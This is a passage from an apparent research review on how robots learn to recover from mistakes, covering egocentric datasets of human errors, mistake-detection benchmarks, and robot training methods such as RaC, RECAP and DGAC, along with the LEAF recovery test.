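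Finally, people can stage only the failures they think of. A brush that misses a tube is easy to foresee, but few people would think to film a plug spinning in crumbling plaster until it had happened to them. The staged failures also may not occur in the same proportions as a robot's own failures, and EgoRecovery doesn't report how often its robot got into each of these states by itself. Other projects avoid this problem by collecting corrections where the robot fails.

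## Video datasets of human mistakes

Researchers building assistants that coach people through cooking or assembly have collected a much wider range of mistakes than the four kinds staged for EgoRecovery. Most of this footage is long first-person video recorded for research. One dataset, Oops!, comes from edited internet video, and two recent datasets, PIE-V and Ego-CoMist, contain artificial mistakes. The datasets differ greatly in whether they show what the person did after the mistake.

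### Where the mistakes come from

Some mistakes happen without any prompting. For *Assembly101* (2022), adults put together and took apart toy vehicles. One attached a toy's cabin before its interior, found that the interior no longer fitted, and had to take the cabin off again. Annotators labelled 15.9% of assembly steps as mistakes and 6.7% as corrections, or about two corrections for every five mistakes. (One correction can undo several mistakes, so this isn't the share that people fixed.)

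The paper's total of 60,000 steps probably counts each step 12 times, once per camera. Otherwise, each recording would average 166 steps, whereas *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (Loginova and Keller, 2026) found an average of 16 in a sample of 25. The dataset therefore probably contains about 800 different mistakes and about 330 corrections.

The cooks in CaptainCook4D (Peddi et al., 2024) made some of their errors deliberately. This ensures that each chosen type of error appears, but a cook told to use too much salt has no reason to correct it. In *Speak When You See It*, Chen (2026) examined the test portion of a coaching benchmark built on this footage. Of its 474 steps, 236 contain a mistake, and none of those has a label showing that the cook eventually succeeded. In 65 cases the next step has the same instruction, so it may be a retry. Loginova and Keller describe a recording in which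 the cook greases a large bowl instead of a small ramekin and keeps using the bowl, while the labels for later steps refer to the ramekin as if the cook had switched.

Other datasets record a learner with a tutor. In *HoloAssist* (2023), an instructor remotely watches a performer's first-person video and speaks up when something goes wrong. The instructors interrupted critical mistakes within five seconds. Performers corrected other mistakes themselves, or the instructor dealt with them later. The footage should therefore contain many recoveries, but they are often prompted by the instructor's voice, which an agent trained on silent video would not hear. *Ego-EXTRA* (2025) contains 50 hours of video recorded in a similar way.

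*Streaming Interventions* (Bhattacharyya, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Ego-MC-Bench, a set of cooking sessions with live feedback from a coach. By Chen's count, 282 of its 298 steps with a mistake end in success after a correction. This differs sharply from CaptainCook4D, although part of the difference arises because the annotators labelled the steps differently.

In 2020, Dave Epstein and colleagues published Oops!, a collection of 20,338 clips from YouTube compilations of accidents. The clips total a little over 50 hours, or about nine seconds each, and annotators marked the moment when the action stopped going to plan. Some edited internet video is therefore full of failures. But the editors of these compilations usually cut to the next clip once the accident has happened, so most recoveries are probably missing, as in the game highlights on Medal. Compilations also favour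 spectacular accidents over small mistakes, such as leaving a screw loose.

The quickest way to get more examples of mistakes is to make them artificially. Ego-CoMist, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues released with their benchmark, turns ordinary cooking videos into about 25,000 training examples of mistakes and corrective feedback. *Mistake Attribution* (2025) describes software that makes far more by pairing clips with the wrong instructions. A clip of someone picking up a bolt counts as a mistake if the instruction says to pick up a hammer. *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities* (2025), a review of the field, puts the total at about 478,000 samples. These samples can teach a model to check a video against an instruction, but they show no failed states or recoveries because nothing goes wrong in the clips.

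| Dataset | Source of mistakes | Size | Error types | Is the recovery recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly101 | Natural | 362 recordings, 513 hours across 12 cameras | Wrong order, wrong attachment, redundant steps | Yes, with its own label |
| CaptainCook4D | Deliberate | 384 recordings, 94.5 hours | Measurement, timing, temperature, technique, missing or misordered steps | Seldom, and without a clear label |
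| HoloAssist | Learners with a tutor | 350 recordings, 166 hours | Marked only as mistakes, without fixed types | Often, with labels for the tutor's interventions |
| Ego-MC-Bench | Cooks with a coach | 39 released sessions, 397 marked mistakes | Cooking errors | Yes, in nearly every case |
| Oops! | Online accidents | 20,338 clips, over 50 hours | Falls, collisions and other mishaps | Probably cut off in most clips |
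| PIE-V | Generated | 50 recordings, 102 mistakes | Five general types | Yes, 27 generated corrections |
| Ego-CoMist | Generated | About 25,000 examples | Cooking errors | As advice to the cook |

### How PIE-V puts mistakes into clean video

PIE-V stands for Psychologically Inspired Error injection for Videos. Loginova and Keller start from recordings in Ego-Exo4D that show a task done correctly, then change each one in seven stages:

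1. The software gives every step a load between 0 and 1, based on how long it takes and how complicated its description is. It then divides the recording into three phases with equal total load.
2. It picks up to five steps to spoil. Each step has a weight of (0.15 + 0.85 × load) × m, where m is about 0.70 in the early phase, 1.33 in the middle and 0.98 at the end. A middle step with a load of 1 is about 13 times as likely to go wrong as an early step with a load of 0.
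3. It chooses an error type: leaving out a step, adding one, replacing one, swapping two, or doing the right step badly. The starting probability of an omission rises from 10% in the early phase to 25% at the end, because people often forget final steps as their attention drops.
4. It decides whether the person notices. The chance depends on the type of error, its severity and the phase, and a heavy load lowers it by up to a quarter. If the person notices, the software chooses whether they act, how many steps later, and how, for example by redoing the step.
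5. A language model rewrites the procedure, including the consequences. If the cook takes a pepper from the fridge instead of a cucumber, the later steps have to wash and chop a pepper.
6. A second model checks that the new sequence is physically possible and that each correction fixes its mistake.
7. Video generators replace the affected stretches, and the rest of the recording stays as it was.

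In one example generated by PIE-V, a person making a latte spills the liquid, cleans up and pours again. Across 50 scenarios from 17 tasks, PIE-V produced 102 mistakes and 27 corrections. Loginova and Keller set the probabilities by hand from psychological theory, so that ratio doesn't measure how often people fix their mistakes. They warn that the generated errors only approximate human ones and may miss unspoken goals and improvised recoveries. They haven't yet shown that training on PIE-V improves a model.

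*Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) supports the warning with evidence from a simulated kitchen. It compares a list of ten planned error types with what people did in 55 episodes without help. The list covered 112 of their errors but missed another 51, nearly a third of the total. Those 51 included 30 problems with the controls and nine cases of loading a cooking station without turning it on.

Loginova and Keller also asked five people to rate PIE-V alongside 25 videos from each of four recorded datasets. The raters judged that 89% of PIE-V's mistakes would affect the task, compared with 74% in CaptainCook4D and 65% in Assembly101. The figure was 51% in EgoPER, a cooking dataset, so about half of its labelled mistakes may need no correction. PIE-V scored 3.4 on a five-point scale for how natural its mistakes seemed, slightly below CaptainCook4D and Assembly101, which both scored 3.7. Loginova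 and Keller designed the rating criteria with PIE-V in mind, so its lead on the first measure deserves some caution.

Generated video is a further problem for training robots. Loginova and Keller had to rewrite many step descriptions by hand because sentences containing "accidentally" often described nothing that a camera would clearly show. MiraBench found that video models also tend to show actions succeeding when they should fail. Even when a generated spill looks convincing, the liquid's motion is a guess, and the cleanup doesn't record real contact between a hand and a cloth.

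### Most projects only try to detect the mistake

Researchers have mostly used these datasets to build systems that detect mistakes or advise the person making them. For example, *PREGO* (2024) and its successor, *TI-PREGO* (2024), train a detector only on correct Assembly101 procedures and treat any departure from them as a mistake. They cut each test recording off at the first mistake, because everything after it would also look abnormal. That makes sense for testing a detector, but it removes the corrections that make Assembly101 unusual.

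Detecting mistakes is hard even when the system doesn't have to suggest a remedy. *Technical Report for Egocentric Mistake Detection for the HoloAssist Challenge* (2025) lists results for a rival system, MR-CAS, which found 63% of the mistakes in HoloAssist, but only 8% of the segments it flagged contained a mistake. Its scores imply that about one segment in twenty contains a mistake, so a flagged segment was only about one and a half times as likely to contain one as a segment chosen at random. Using such a detector to find recoveries in thousands of hours of raw video would save a developer little work.

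Ego-MC-Bench tests whether a model can coach someone through a recipe. Every five seconds, the model receives the video from the start of the current step and must decide whether the step is complete and, if not, whether something has gone wrong. A reported mistake counts as correct if the report comes within 15 seconds of an annotated mistake. The main score is F1, calculated as 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of reported mistakes that are correct and R is the share of annotated mistakes that the model detects.

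Chen found that a timer that ignores the video can beat every result published for the benchmark. It raises an alarm 25 seconds into each step and marks the step complete at 30 seconds. This works because the 15-second margins around the annotated events cover 29% of the running time, so a guess at a typical moment is often close enough. The timer is useless as a coach because it interrupts every step that lasts more than 25 seconds.

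| Method, tested on Ego-MC-Bench | Mistake F1 | Mistake-free steps confirmed on time |
|---|---|---|
| Timer that never sees the video | 0.373 | 0% |
| Best published result, a small model trained partly on Ego-CoMist | 0.27 | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, without special training | 0.324 | 38% |
| Chen's small model, without paired examples | 0.337 | 48% |
| Chen's small model, with paired examples | 0.246 | 59% |

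The paired examples come from two steps of the same recording, at the same number of seconds into each step. In only one of them is the step complete or has a mistake happened. Because the elapsed time is the same, the model has to use the video to tell them apart, much as CureWM's matched pairs made a world model use the action. With these pairs, Chen's model raised fewer false alarms and confirmed more steps on time, but it detected fewer mistakes, only 18% of them.

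A detection also earns credit for its timing alone, even if the model names the wrong mistake. When Chen checked 25 of the model's detections, the model had named the annotated mistake in 9, part of it in 3 and a different mistake in 13. *GuideMe* (2026), a benchmark covering several kinds of task, also found no model that could coach reliably without special training, mainly because the models were poor at choosing when to speak.

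### Does recognising an error help to correct it?

Detecting a mistake and correcting it require different data. A detector estimates the probability that something is wrong given the observation o, whereas a policy has to choose an action, π(a | o). A detector may not need training examples of mistakes; the one in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection* (2026) uses none. A person who hears "the plug is spinning, try a fatter one" already knows how to back out the screw and pull the plug, but a robot would find those steps hard, and the advice doesn't explain them.

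An agent can also correct an error without recognising it. A policy that has learned to steer left whenever the road appears on the left will return to the centre without detecting that it had drifted. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that computer-use agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors by themselves, and that in 172 of those cases they gave no visible sign of having recognised the error. They did give a sign in the other 553, but this doesn't show that recognition caused the recovery, because an error that is easy to notice may also be easy to fix.

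Recognizing mistakes should help most when a failed state looks like an ordinary one, as with the spinning plug. A policy that works from one image would keep turning, but a detector that measured progress could stop it. EgoRecovery's robot recovered less often with its gate always open, which suggests that detecting when to correct helps. But that robot had also trained on corrections, and without them detection would only have made it stop.

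### RxBrain's 32 hours

*RxBrain* (2026), a planning model from Tencent and its partners, is one of the few agents trained on this kind of footage. It predicts the steps of a task together with images of their results. Its developers used 32.2 hours of HoloAssist because they thought the dataset's mistakes and corrective interventions add actions that clean demonstrations lack. They also used 39.4 hours of CaptainCook4D for its departures from the plan. Together these make up 0.14% of a 50,177-hour collection. Any benefit from such a small share would be hard to detect in the model's overall results.

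The way RxBrain's developers prepared the video may also have made it harder for RxBrain to learn from mistakes. Their software divides each recording into steps and labels each step with a name, a description and images from before and after. It also stores the source, the camera viewpoint and the step's place in the sequence, but not whether the step was a mistake. If somebody puts a battery in upside down and then turns it round, RxBrain can learn to predict both steps as parts of the same plan. That is acceptable for predicting consequences, but a robot that follows the plan might start by inserting the battery the wrong way.

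A filter also removes steps without a clear visible change or a definite end. It would probably keep the step with the battery, which is visibly the wrong way up, and remove one in which a screw turns several times without tightening.

### What a robot would need from the labels

For control, the most useful labels would separate the mistake from the correction. EgoRecovery's results depended heavily on marking where each correction ended. Assembly101 comes closest among the natural datasets because it labels corrections as separate steps. But each label covers a whole step, so it doesn't show which part of the movement fixed the problem.

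The timing of several other moments in a mistake also matters. In the bracket job, the mistake begins when the woman picks a thin plug, becomes visible when the screw keeps turning, and ends in a recovery when the fatter plug holds. *DIVE* (2026), a test of live assistants that draws on PIE-V and CaptainCook4D, adds a label for the earliest moment when a viewer could identify the mistake. *Mistake Attribution* marks the moment when the departure from the instruction can no longer be undone, and notes that earlier datasets lack this label. A robot could use it to learn when to stop trying to save an attempt and start again.

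Labels for what the person should have done don't always show how to recover from a mistake. *Post-Training VLMs for Video Mistake Detection* (2026) pairs each mistaken step in EgoPER with its correct version, such as "stir using knife" with "stir using spoon". Here the cook can swap the knife for the spoon. But if the cook has poured too much salt into a soup, the correct version is to add less, which is no longer possible. A robot needs an action it can take from that point, such as adding water, and a label for whether it worked.

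Finally, training a policy requires movement data. HoloAssist is probably the best starting point because it includes hand positions, depth and gaze as well as mistakes and interventions. Someone would still have to mark each correction, record whether the performer or the tutor noticed the problem, and convert the hand's path into one a gripper can follow. Mistakes also often come from pressing too hard or too lightly, and none of the recordings measures finger force.

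## Corrections made from a robot's own failures

Anyone who films human mistakes for a robot has to guess which mistakes the robot will make. Many roboticists would rather let the robot fail, because they think recoveries must start from its own errors and video of people can at most prepare it. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RaC* that a policy's mistakes depend so closely on the policy that demonstrating recoveries from staged failures is unlikely to work. They didn't test this, and *EgoRecovery* later found that staged recoveries do help, at least when the robot is tested on the same kinds of failure.

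The evidence here comes from teleoperated and autonomous robots. One method also uses human video, taken from research datasets rather than edited internet footage.

### Nearly half the attempts thrown away

Operators already produce many failures while recording robot data, and most teams delete them. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*. They recorded 450 attempts by people teleoperating a simulated robot to plug chargers into a power strip, and 218 (48%) failed. Keeping only the successes would make the task look easier than it is. A three-socket strip accounts for 60% of the attempts but only 41% of the successes, because people failed with it far more often than with a two-socket strip.

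Success-only data therefore has much the same gap as edited video, and the runs that are kept do little to fill it. Hu and colleagues checked a 1% sample of DROID, a large collection of teleoperated recordings. Only 3.68% of the sampled episodes included a recovery, which they define as a move back to an earlier, familiar situation. They found corrections, which fix a problem by completing the current step directly, in 16.58%.

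Restoring failures to the training data can make a robot perform worse. Park and colleagues trained one version of π0, a vision-language-action model, on successes alone, and a second version on successes and failures with the reward as an extra input. They also built VINE, which adds a planner to π0, and tested the planner with and without the failure data.

| Model | Trained on failures? | Plugging in chargers | Packing a drawer |
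|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | No | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| π0 with reward input | Yes | 30.0% | 50.8% |
| VINE's planner, scored by confidence | No | 50.0% | 66.3% |
| VINE's planner, scored by chance of success | Yes | 61.1% | 75.2% |

VINE's planner estimates the probability that each of several sequences of steps will reach the goal before the situation becomes hopeless. Failed attempts are useful for this because successes alone provide no failures to compare them with. In one test, VINE moved a bowl out of a drawer before putting a piece of salmon in, while π0 ran into the bowl.

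The planner learns to avoid failures but not to recover from them. It normally chooses the whole plan before the robot moves, and a separate controller, trained only on successes, carries it out. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this controller can do little to correct itself once something pushes it off course. The planner also learns from the operators' failures rather than the policy's own.

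### RaC: back up, then try again

RaC collects recoveries while the robot's policy is running. It builds on the variant of DAgger in which a person takes the controls when the robot errs, and adds two rules for that person to follow.

1. Operators record complete demonstrations, and the researchers train a first policy on them.
2. The policy attempts the task while an operator watches with a virtual-reality controller in hand. Holding down a button transfers control to the operator, who steps in when a failure seems imminent.
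3. The operator moves the robot back to a familiar position. A heat map on the operator's screen shows where the grippers spent their time in the original demonstrations.
4. From there, the operator completes the current step of the task.
5. The run ends, even if later steps remain.
6. The researchers add the operator's actions to the training data, along with any runs that the robot completed without help. They leave out the robot's actions from all other runs, then train a new policy and repeat the process.

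Hu and colleagues argue that backing up first, although it undoes progress, is easier to learn than finishing from an awkward position. To put a shirt on a hanger, the robot can start with the hanger almost anywhere above the shirt, but the collar has to go on in one particular way. A rough move back is therefore enough to allow another attempt, and the robot already has many examples of what to do from there.

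Retries can make a large difference over a long task. Suppose a robot succeeds at each of a task's five steps 90% of the time. It will finish the task in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of runs. If it can retry each step once, with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task 95% of the time. This calculation assumes that a failed attempt does no damage and that the retry isn't bound to fail for the same reason. Neither assumption would hold for the spinning plug, where another turn of the screw only widens the hole. RaC's policy chooses its actions from current camera images and arm readings, so, like NitroGen, it has no record of what it has already tried.

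Ending the run after an intervention keeps the data close to what the robot will face alone. If the run continued, its later steps would start from a scene that the operator had partly arranged. In a simulated assembly task, policies improved faster when the researchers ended runs this way than when they let them continue.

Hu and colleagues tested RaC on that simulated task and on three real tasks with a two-armed robot: hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight container and packing a burger into a takeaway box. Each real task has five to seven steps. The table compares shirt hanging with earlier results from other laboratories.

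| Method | Shirt-hanging data | Success |
|---|---|---|
| ALOHA Unleashed | About 89 hours, 5,345 demonstrations | 75.0% |
| GR-3 | 116 hours, plus image and text data | About 63.6% |
| RaC | 5 hours | 78.3% |

These teams used different robots and somewhat different versions of the task, so the saving of more than tenfold is only a rough guide. On their own robot, Hu and colleagues found that RaC needed at most half as much data as ordinary demonstrations. That saving is still substantial, and it is a better estimate of what the method adds. Their count of human data leaves out runs that needed no help, although an operator still had to watch them.

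RaC also beat the older practice of letting operators intervene as they liked. Without the rule about backing up, operators mostly pushed the task forward and recorded three to ten times as much correction as recovery. With the rule, the ratio stayed between one and two.

Hu and colleagues counted how often the robot backed up to recover in its successful runs. Across successive versions of the policy, the success rate rose roughly in a straight line with the average number of recoveries. The successful runs also took longer than those of policies trained on ordinary demonstrations. This is what one would expect if recoveries were rescuing runs that would otherwise have failed. But later policies also had more data of every kind, and the researchers didn't test the same policy with and without retries, so the correlation can't show how much the recoveries contributed.

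### RECAP: failures with labels

In runs where an operator steps in, RaC discards everything the robot did by itself. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence describe RECAP, a method that can keep this data. RECAP labels each short stretch of action by how much it helped, which lets a VLA train on failed runs without copying the mistakes in them.

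The labels come from a value function, a network that estimates from the camera images and the instruction how well a run is going. Every step costs one point, a successful run ends with no further cost, and a failed run ends with a large penalty. The value V(o) is the total the robot can expect from situation o onwards. If it is on course to finish in 100 steps, V is −100. The advantage of the next N steps is

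A = (points during those N steps) + V(o after N steps) − V(o now).

Suppose the robot has 100 steps to go and acts for ten of them:

- If it now has 90 steps to go, A = −10 − 90 + 100 = 0. It made the expected progress.
- If it knocks something over and has 130 steps to go, A = −10 − 130 + 100 = −40.
- If it finds a quicker way and has 80 steps to go, A = −10 − 80 + 100 = 10.

RECAP turns this number into a short text label in the policy's input. Actions above a threshold set for each task get "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on all of them, so it learns p(a | o, label) rather than p(a | o). When the robot is working, the developers always supply the positive label. Because each action has its own label, the policy can learn to imitate a good grasp from a failed run and treat a fumble in a successful run as a poor action.

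The method can also give credit for a step that undoes earlier work. In the bracket job, a screw whose plug is spinning will never tighten, even if it is already most of the way in. The expected time to finish is long while the plug is spinning and much shorter once the hole is empty, so a good value function would give a positive label to taking the screw out. It could learn this only from runs in which a plug had spun, which success-only data would lack.

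People only have to record whether each run succeeded, which is much less work than marking the start and end of every correction. The value function then has to identify which action caused the problem. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a plain-language account of the project, gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. If the robot grips it at the wrong angle, it struggles several steps later to insert it. The value should fall at the grip. That can work only if the bad grip is visible and the value function has learned that such grips tend to end badly.

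Operators may also step in during a run. Their corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function estimates. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts intervene inconsistently and that taking over disrupts the run, so they use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes. They use the robot's own attempts to improve finer details, such as speed.

### What practice added

Physical Intelligence first trained the value function and the VLA on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. It then trained the VLA on demonstrations of each task before collecting one or more rounds of practice. On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot then made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

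Some of the tests used no human corrections at all:

| Task | Practice in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 unaided runs | Over 90% success after one round, and 50% more successes per hour after two |
| Assembling boxes | 600 unaided runs and 360 with corrections | About 90% success at folding and at labelling the box |
| Folding a T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 unaided runs | 97% success |

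The collar test is the clearest case of removing one particular mistake. The researchers laid the shirt out in a way that often made the earlier policy fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds, the robot nearly always folded it correctly, though nobody had shown it how to fix the problem. It must already have got the collar right sometimes, since otherwise there would have been no successes to reinforce.

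Both unaided practice and corrections seem to matter. In *π*0.6*, the conference version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) report a further test on T-shirts and shorts. A policy trained only on demonstrations and corrections did worse than one that also trained on the robot's unaided runs. They found that the relative value of corrections and unaided runs varied by task, and that using both generally worked best.

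None of these tests started the robot from a failed state, so the gains could come from faster work or fewer first mistakes as well as better recoveries. In box assembly, most of the remaining failures happened because the robot ran out of time. The final policy in the main comparison also had more data than the policy trained on demonstrations, so the comparison shows that practice helps, but not that a robot learns more from its own failures than from the same number of new demonstrations.

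Labels helped here, but the reward input made π0 worse in Park and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that their reward described only the outcome of a whole attempt, so every good grasp in a failed attempt would count as part of a failure. RECAP can separate the grasp from what went wrong afterwards. It also trains with advantage labels from the start and on far more data, which could also explain the difference. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

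Physical Intelligence's 2026 successor, π0.7, extends the labelling so that notes can describe how a robot did something as well as whether it helped. The company adds notes such as "lower quality" or "lower speed" to a robot's weaker attempts before training on them. The developers can then ask for good, fast work when the robot is running.

### DGAC: corrections proposed by models trained on human video

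Even a perfectly labelled failure doesn't contain the action that would have worked. In RaC, an operator supplies that action. In RECAP, it comes from an operator or from another attempt in which the robot got it right. *Learning from Failure* proposes a third source, Dynamics-Guided Action Correction (DGAC), which uses models pretrained on human video to generate and compare possible fixes.

The researchers pretrained a policy, a dynamics model and a value model on about a million samples from datasets of people handling objects, including EgoDex. The dynamics model is a compact world model that predicts image features and the movement of points in the scene instead of full video. The value model estimates progress towards success. To reduce the embodiment gap, they described each action by the position and angle of the wrist and how far the hand had closed, which suits both a hand and a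 gripper.

The robot then spent about three hours trying simple interactions by itself, such as closing a drawer. It failed in 27% of about 400 episodes. The researchers used all of these episodes to adapt the dynamics and value models to the robot and to show them robot failures, which are scarce in the human video. For each new task, they trained the policy on 25 teleoperated demonstrations and let it make 20 attempts. DGAC then processed the failed ones:

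1. For each moment in a failed run, it searches the robot's successful runs for one with a similar value and a similar appearance. If nothing is close enough, it proposes no correction.
2. It generates several possible movements, each 30 steps long, that combine what the policy would do in the failed state with what it would do in the successful one.
3. The dynamics model predicts the result of each movement.
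4. The value model scores the results, and DGAC selects the movement with the highest score.
5. That movement replaces the failed action in the training data, and the policy trains on it with an advantage label much like RECAP's.

Step 2 works because the policy builds a movement by starting with random noise and adjusting it repeatedly. If v is the adjustment for the failed state and v′ the one for the successful state, DGAC uses

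v + w(v′ − v),

with w drawn at random between 0.1 and 1. A small w favours the scene in front of the robot, and a large w favours the movement that worked before. Simply copying the successful movement did poorly, presumably because the objects were in slightly different places.

After another 20 attempts and a second round of correction, the researchers compared DGAC with other methods on five household tasks performed by a mobile robot.

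| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning on the 25 demonstrations | 41.3% |
| RECAP without human corrections | 61.3% |
| RISE, which trains on attempts imagined by a video world model | 76.0% |
| DGAC | 85.3% |

On two more tasks with a fixed robot arm, success rose from 36.7% to 70.0%. Over all seven tasks, it rose from 42 successes in 105 trials (40%) to 85 (81%), a difference too large to be luck. DGAC's lead over RISE is only seven trials in 75, which could be luck. The comparison with RECAP also leaves out the operators' corrections, an important part of that method. People still reset the scene after each attempt and recorded whether it had succeeded, but they never showed the robot how to correct its mistakes.

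*Learning from Failure* also tests recovery. The researchers restored 30 failed states and had the robot carry out one of DGAC's proposed movements before the original policy took over. The robot recovered from 19 of the 30 states with the highest-scoring movement, 10 with the middle one and one with the lowest. The models' scores therefore separated useful corrections from useless ones well, although the highest-scoring movement still failed in more than a third of cases.

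Training on poorly chosen corrections was worse than training on none. When the researchers picked corrections at random from the same proposals, the final policy succeeded in 52.0% of trials, compared with 62.7% for a policy trained on the same runs without corrections. A developer who used an optimistic world model to choose the corrections could have the same problem.

### How much the human video contributed

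The researchers repeated the whole process with different pretraining. One version replaced the human video with the same amount of recorded robot data from DROID.

| Pretraining of the policy | Pretraining of the dynamics and value models | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 52.0% |
| Robot data | Robot data | 61.3% |
| Robot data | Human video | 69.3% |
| Human video | Human video | 85.3% |

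Human video produced a much better result than robot data, even though the robot data had no such embodiment gap. Eight of the 24 percentage points came from changing the models that judge corrections, and the other 16 came from changing the policy, which both performs the task and proposes the corrections. The researchers suggest that human video helped because it covers a wider range of household objects and scenes, but the two collections also differ in camera angle and tasks.

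These results fit the claim that video can at most prepare a robot. The robot succeeded in 85.3% of trials with human video, demonstrations and practice, compared with 52.0% without the video and 41.3% without the practice. The video therefore seems to have greatly increased what the robot could learn from 40 attempts at each task.

The models still needed experience on the robot. When the researchers skipped the three hours of general practice, the final success rate fell from 85.3% to 65.3%, although the models still trained on the later attempts at each task. With half of the practice episodes, the rate was 78.7%. Those episodes taught the models both how the robot's movements affect objects and what its failures look like, so the drop doesn't show how much the failures alone contributed.

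### Repairs close to success

Two people sorted 37 failed runs by the situation when the error began, to find out which failures DGAC could use. In small errors, the gripper was within about 3 centimetres of where it would have been in a successful run. In larger ones, it was further away, but the robot could still have finished the task. In the rest, the scene had changed so much that the robot could no longer finish.

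| Failure | Runs | Runs that produced training corrections | Share of moments used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small error | 14 | 14 | 55% |
| Larger error | 15 | 10 | 24% |
| Beyond recovery | 8 | 3 | 18% |

DGAC mostly repairs attempts that nearly worked. This suggests that a model can learn enough from video with few failures to judge a grasp that lands slightly to one side, because such video still shows how objects respond to a hand and what progress looks like. ALVINN's shifted images covered similarly small deviations.

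About 7% of the training corrections were for runs that no action could have saved, so those corrections were mistakes. DGAC accepted them because the scene still looked similar enough to a successful one, even though something irreversible had happened.

The weak results on larger errors are not entirely due to the human video. DGAC looks for a similar successful state only in the robot's own runs, not in the videos, so it proposes nothing when those runs contain no good match. The researchers call the lack of matching successes the method's main limitation. They didn't pretrain the models on human video containing more mistakes, so it is unknown whether such video would help the models judge larger corrections.

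Some recoveries would still be impossible even with better judgement, because each correction covers a single movement of 30 steps. Replacing a spinning plug takes many movements, and none of the early ones makes the bracket look closer to finished. A robot that had succeeded only with the first plug would also have no similar state to compare with.

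## Tests of recovery, and of training on imperfect attempts

A robot's success rate usually doesn't show whether it recovered from mistakes or avoided making any. LEAF, a test published in November 2026, distinguishes the two cases by logging when something goes wrong during a run and whether the robot fixes it. Its developers also trained robots on failed attempts, and the poor results support those who prefer clean data. All the evidence here comes from simulated or real robots, not edited internet video.

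### Slips and traps

*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides failures into slips and traps. A slip is a small error in execution, such as a missed grasp, and repeating the action usually fixes it. In a trap, the obvious plan doesn't work in that scene, so the robot needs a different one. The spinning wall plug is a trap, and so is the task of unlocking a box with a key that turns only anticlockwise. Most systems try clockwise first, and the key won't move until they change direction.

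LEAF contains 40 simulated tabletop tasks for a one-armed robot. Each task has a cause of failure that is hard to spot in the camera images.

| Cause of failure | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned movement | 3 | The arm always stops slightly to one side of where it was sent |
| Disturbed objects | 10 | Lifting a ketchup bottle knocks a box off the tray |
| Impossible approach | 4 | A card is too thin to pinch until the robot slides it over an edge |
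| Misjudged shape | 5 | A nearly invisible lid covers the box that the cubes should go into |
| Misjudged physics | 12 | One of four similar boxes is an empty carton that collapses under a stack |
| Three causes in a row | 6 | The grasp misses, the card won't lift, and the loaded tray turns when pushed |

Xie and colleagues made three versions of each task, 120 instances in all, and checked every instance with two scripted programs. One program was given the hidden cause and completed the task, while the other followed the standard plan and failed, as intended.

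*FLARE* (2026), a method for training robots to recover, divides failures by the state of the objects afterward. If the objects are still usable, the robot should retry. If something has toppled over, the robot needs a separate skill to reset the scene. The locked box would call for a retry, since nothing has moved, but a retry in the same direction would fail again.

Robots can recover from some slips without demonstrations of recovery. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) describes a controller that retraces the arm's recent movements after a predicted failure, then returns control to the same VLA. This gives the robot another try at a missed grasp, but it doesn't supply a new plan for a trap.

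### How LEAF scores a run

The robot receives an instruction that doesn't mention the trap. Nobody tells it whether it has succeeded until it declares the task finished or runs out of its allowance of time and commands. After a failed attempt, the scene usually resets with the same hidden cause, and the robot can try up to three times. (In six tasks the scene stays as the robot left it, because a reset would clear up the mess that the robot is supposed to fix.)

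A program with full access to the simulation logs each trap the robot triggers and, in some tasks, each step it completes, undoes or restores. It then gives the run one of four outcomes:

- **Clean success:** the robot completes the task on the first attempt without an error.
- **In-attempt recovery:** it makes an error on the first attempt, repairs it and completes the task.
- **Cross-attempt recovery:** it fails the first attempt and succeeds on the second or third.
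- **Failure:** it fails all three.

First-attempt success includes both clean successes and recoveries within the attempt. A later attempt might succeed by luck, so Xie and colleagues also gave some retries to a fresh agent with no record of the earlier failure.

### Policies trained on successes, and agents that reason

Xie and colleagues tested six general multimodal agents, which interpret images, reason in words and move the arm by calling software tools. None of the agents had been trained on LEAF's tasks. The researchers also fine-tuned four robot policies on 511 successful runs. Two of the policies, π0.5 and DM0.5-MEM, are VLAs. The other two are world action models, which combine a policy with a model built to predict video.

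| System | Instances tested | First attempt | Within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 120 | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 120 | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 120 | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 120 | 7.5% | 24.2% |
| DM0.5-MEM | 31 | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| OpenWAM-α | 31 | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| π0.5 | 31 | 6.5% | 22.6% |
| FastWAM | 31 | 6.5% | 6.5% |

GPT-6 Astra rarely completed a task without an error. Of its 60 first-attempt successes, 52 (87%) included a repair. It succeeded on a later attempt in another 44 instances and failed in 16.

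The agents and the policies took different tests. The policies' test had one instance of each of 31 tasks and left out the misaligned movements and the six long tasks. This difference doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-6 Astra's scores on the same 31 tasks work out to 47 successes in 93 instances, or 51%. The policies had also trained on other instances of these tasks, so they had examples of strategies that the agents had to discover. But an agent could name a target position and leave the details to a controller, whereas the policies had to output a small movement 20 times a second.

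Training on 511 successful runs was not enough to make these policies reliable. The runs came from agents like GPT-6 Astra, whose successes usually included repairs, so the "success-only" data probably contained many recoveries. The policies' low scores therefore can't be blamed simply on missing recoveries.

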